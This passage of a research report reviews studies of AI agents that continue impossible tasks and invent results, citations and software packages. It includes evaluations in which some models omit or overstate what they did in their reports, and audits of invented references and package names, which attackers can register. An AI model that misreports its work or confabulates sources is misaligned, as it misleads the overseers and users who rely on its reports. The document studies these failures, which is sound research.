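| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 57.8% | 2.6% to 4.1% |

Qwen3.5 122B could evidently recognise most missing tools when planning, yet it went ahead with more than half of the same tasks when it worked alone. A lack of knowledge does not easily explain this difference. Pressure to finish is one possible reason, but the model may also have failed to check the tools until it had to write a plan. A planner that rejected every task would score 0% on this measure, so the low rates are good only if the planner rarely rejects tasks that the executor could have done.

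A more direct approach is to record what an agent concludes separately from what it does. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) used a search source that the researchers could make fail at a chosen moment. Agents correctly judged that the results were useless, then kept querying the same source. When shown a running count of their useless results, they didn't use it to decide when to stop, and they followed a written stopping rule only partly at best. Only Claude Sonnet 5 based its decision to stop partly on the evidence without being prompted to.

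The researchers then added a step that required each agent to take its judgements into account before continuing. The agents now stopped when the evidence warranted it, and every model succeeded more often on the failing source. They also stopped at the same point when the researchers doubled the search budget. Doubling the budget is a useful check for any agent, because one that stops for lack of evidence should stop at the same point whatever its budget, rather than use up the extra.

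An agent can be pushed to continue without inventing a result. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), agents tended to settle on the first defensible idea and write their report after one shallow pass. An outside program blocked this early ending and required more work. In one run, the agent searched further, found nothing better and kept the original method as its answer. The agent may have had less incentive to oversell its work because the program, rather than the agent, controlled when the work was good enough.

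Two newer models in Epoch AI's evaluation, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had apparently memorised the SDPO paper, so they had the knowledge that the first two models lacked. Astra scored highest using a partial version of SDPO but never mentioned SDPO in its report. Fable 5.1 tried the method, abandoned it, and presented as its main novelty a change that contributed little to its score. Knowing the answer evidently didn't make the reports candid, though the comparison isn't controlled because these are different models from the first two.

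*Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) creates unsolvable tasks by withholding information, removing a tool, hiding an image or adding contradictory requirements. Contradictory requirements make the most useful test, because the request already contains everything the agent needs to recognise the problem. If an agent spots the contradiction when asked about it but still writes a plan when told to produce one, it didn't fail to stop for lack of knowledge.

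Researchers could combine these methods by giving agents four versions of the same impossible task. The researchers would tell half of the agents which tool is missing. Within each half, some agents would have to submit a result, while others could earn full marks for explaining why they couldn't finish. If telling agents about the missing tool was enough to stop them from making up results, they had failed to notice it was missing. If they still made up results and stopped only when an honest explanation earned marks, the cause would be the demand for a result, and rewarding agents for abstaining would be the more promising remedy.

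## Records of invented references and software packages

Hardly anyone checks every item in the lists that models write in everyday use. Bibliographies and recommended software packages are easier to check than most lists, because anyone can look up whether a cited article or package exists. Researchers have used both to find out whether confabulated items reach real users, and whether they are more common where a subject has few sources.

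### Citations for mental-health reviews

In June 2025, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for six literature reviews. The reviews covered three disorders with literatures of different sizes: depression (huge), binge eating disorder (moderate) and body dysmorphic disorder (small). For each disorder, they requested a general overview and a review of digital treatments, each about 2,000 words long with at least 20 citations.

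The researchers looked for all 176 references in Google Scholar, PubMed and other catalogues. They found no trace of 35 of them, or 20%.

| Review | References | Real | Invented | Share invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, general | 35 | 34 | 1 | 3% |
| Depression, digital treatments | 33 | 30 | 3 | 9% |
| Binge eating, general | 36 | 30 | 6 | 17% |
| Binge eating, digital treatments | 24 | 13 | 11 | 46% |
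| Body dysmorphic, general | 31 | 21 | 10 | 32% |
| Body dysmorphic, digital treatments | 17 | 13 | 4 | 24% |

GPT-4o invented 6% of its references for depression, 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. These rates fit the idea that a model invents more when it has seen fewer sources, but one result doesn't. Digital treatments for body dysmorphic disorder have the fewest trials, yet GPT-4o invented a smaller share of references in that review than in two others. It also gave only 17 references there, fewer than the prompt asked for, perhaps because it knew less. Chance could also explain this, since there was only one output per prompt. The paper's significance tests make the differences between disorders look more certain than they are, because the tests treat 176 references from only six texts as independent.

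The demand for 20 citations can't explain all the inventions. Four of the six reviews had enough real references to meet it, yet those four contain 20 of the 35 invented ones. However, Linardon and colleagues didn't vary the number of citations they asked for, whereas the controlled tests of list length did.

The invented references were not easy to spot. GPT-4o gave a DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication, for 33 of them, and 21 of those DOIs led to a real article on another subject. In an earlier test, from 2023, 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were invented, so GPT-4o was no clear improvement on GPT-4, though the two tests covered different subjects. GPT-4o is now an old model, and citing references is a different task for an assistant that searches first.

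### Invented references in published papers

The biggest audits examine published papers. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* describes one that appeared in *The Lancet* in May 2026 and covered 2.5 million biomedical papers published since January 2023. The auditors found 4,046 invented references among 97.1 million, in 2,810 papers, according to an announcement by the University of Eastern Finland, which took part. That is only one reference in 24,000, but the share of papers with an invented reference is rising fast. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) gives the audit's figures by year: one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

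In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched scholarly databases for the titles of 111 million references from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, and counted those with no match. Some references had no match even before chatbots existed, because of typing errors or obscure sources, so they subtracted that earlier rate and treated the excess as invented. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

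For PubMed Central, Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in August 2025 alone, twice what the *Lancet* audit found in more than three years. The *Lancet* count is best read as a minimum, because the audit covered only the open-access part of PubMed Central. As Practical Neurology points out, it also left out references without PubMed identifiers, and it estimated how many of the references it flagged were actually invented but not how many invented references it missed. Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be too high if ordinary unmatched references have also become more common since 2022.

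Neither audit proves that a language model wrote any particular reference, and fraudulent "paper mills" are another possible source. The aggregate evidence is stronger. On arXiv, subfields whose abstracts show more signs of AI-assisted writing also have more invented references, with a correlation of 0.44.

Rates of invented references are highest in the social sciences and computer science, but researchers in those fields also use AI more. That could produce the same difference, so it is hard to tell whether thin literature matters.

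Invented references are spread across many papers, with only a few in each. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by 0.1 points. The lists that models write can contain a far higher share of false references than published bibliographies do, because authors delete references they don't recognise and add ones they know.

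Later checks catch few invented references. The researchers traced bioRxiv preprints to their journal versions and found that 85% of the references they had counted as invented were still there.

#### Conferences and false alarms

Conference papers show a similar rise. The company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and found 100 invented references in 53 of them (*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, 2026). Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference (*HalluCitation Matters*, 2026). At SIGCSE, a computing-education conference, invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026 (*Testing Our Foundations*, 2026).

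When the true rate is this low, even a small error rate in checking can produce more false positives than there are invented references. The computing-education audit started with 464 suspicious references across several venues and confirmed only 30. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects its own first version, which reported that 17% of references in 50 survey papers on AI were invented. Rechecking against the papers' source files lowered the figure to about 0.14%.

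Badalova and Mayr tested five checking tools on 104 references, 33 of them false or faulty. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. At those rates, if 39 of 10,000 references were invented (the arXiv rate), it would catch 38 and wrongly flag about 5,000 others. The test documents were unusually messy, so this probably exaggerates the problem, but an audit that relies on such a tool without checking by hand is of little use.

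### Court filings

The legal scholar Damien Charlotin keeps a public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, reported 116 cases in May 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gives a total of about 712 by the end of that year, and Vaquill (2026) reports 2,184 as of 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

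These figures show that invented citations reach courts, but they aren't a rate. Nobody knows how many filings used AI and contained no false citations, or how many false citations went unnoticed. The count would rise if more people used chatbots for legal work, or if judges checked more carefully, even if models were improving. Charlotin says that the list does not track all fake citations.

The list also rarely shows how the error arose. A false citation doesn't necessarily come from a model answering from memory, since legal research tools that retrieve documents have confabulated too, at rates of 17% to 33% in a 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Press reports have the same gaps. For example, Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a $440,000 report with faulty references, but a single case can't be used to estimate how common such errors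 are.

### Software packages that don't exist

Programmers install packages of ready-made code by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can register the name and publish malicious code under it, which is known as slopsquatting.

In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues tested 16 models on questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow and on tasks that Llama 2 wrote from descriptions of real packages. The models produced 576,000 code samples. For each sample, the researchers asked the model that wrote it which packages the code needed and, separately, which packages would help with the original task. The answers contained 2.23 million package names, 19.7% of them for packages that didn't exist. This rate averaged 5.2% for OpenAI's models and 21.7%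 for models with downloadable weights.

The researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced a false name, ten times each, to see whether the same name would recur. In 43% of cases it came back every time, so it was not an accident of sampling, and in 39% it never came back. The settings may partly explain this split. In the main experiment, the models answered the package questions at a temperature of 0.01, which is almost greedy decoding, but wrote the code at 0.7. If the reruns used the same settings, a name that depended only on the task would nearly always return, while a name that depended on freshly written code might not.

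Three of four models could tell valid names from invented ones with more than 75% accuracy when asked about them one at a time. So these models, too, could often reject an item that they would put on a list.

Spracklen and colleagues also found that models naming a wider variety of packages had higher error rates, and recommend that models stick to well-known packages. The advice may be sound, but the correlation is weak support for it because most invented names came from only one model, so a model that invents more names will automatically have a longer list of distinct ones.

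#### Newer models

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026. The share of package mentions that were false ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only model with downloadable weights, had a rate of 4.8%. Earlier versions of the paper gave rates about a quarter higher, mainly because Churilov had counted correct import statements as errors when a module's name differed from its package's.

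Small models remain much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight of them invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Giving the models retrieved information cut the rate to 11.5%.

Churilov's results also include some of the best evidence that thin sources matter, although the paper doesn't discuss it. Half of the prompts cover topics or packages that were popular in 2023, and the rest cover older ones.

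| Prompts | Older topics | Topics popular in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow questions | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| Tasks written by Llama 2 | 4.8% | 5.4% |

All five models did worse on the 2023 topics with both kinds of prompt. Spracklen and colleagues saw the same difference in 2024 and blamed it partly on models' training data ending too early. That explanation hardly works for models released between October 2025 and March 2026. More likely, people have written less about the newer packages, though the newer tasks might also be harder.

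A package name invented by five models is more dangerous than one invented by a single model, because an attacker could reach users of all five by registering it once. Churilov found 104 such names. About six months later, 25 of all 2,282 invented names had been registered, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The people who registered the others may have been attackers, researchers or programmers who chose the name by coincidence.

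Both package studies used realistic prompts but observed no users. Nesbitt (2025), in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*, describes the logs that registries keep of requests for packages that don't exist. These would be closer to a record of real use, since they would show which false names people or their coding agents had tried to install.

### Testing the three marks

None of these datasets, as published, can be used to test for all three marks of failure at exhaustion. The audits of papers don't report where in a bibliography the invented references appear. Even if they did, the order would mean little, because many bibliographies are alphabetical and authors have edited them. Charlotin's table gives the number of fabricated authorities in each case, but not the total number cited, their order or what the user asked for.

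The package lists have no requested length, which is an advantage, but the instructions said that an answer must begin with the name of a package, so a model that knew of nothing suitable could not say so without breaking them. The lists are also too short to show much about running out. Spracklen and colleagues collected about two names per request, and Churilov's figures work out at less than one package mention per response. A false name in such a list is usually the first or second item, so it more likely comes from a wrong association, or from a model that knew no suitable package, than from a model that had run out of true names.

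Linardon and colleagues come closest, because they published the full text of GPT-4o's reviews. Someone could record the order in which each review first cites its sources and check whether the invented ones come late, and later for depression than for body dysmorphic disorder. Five of the six reviews cited more than the required 20 references, so the model could have stopped after the twentieth. Six texts are too few to settle the question. A proper test would run the same prompts many times on a current model, with search turned off and no minimum number of citations.

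Such a test would still miss omissions, because a bibliography doesn't show which real articles the model failed to cite. Among the field records, only Chen and colleagues' 43,227 school-test items provide any evidence on missing answers.
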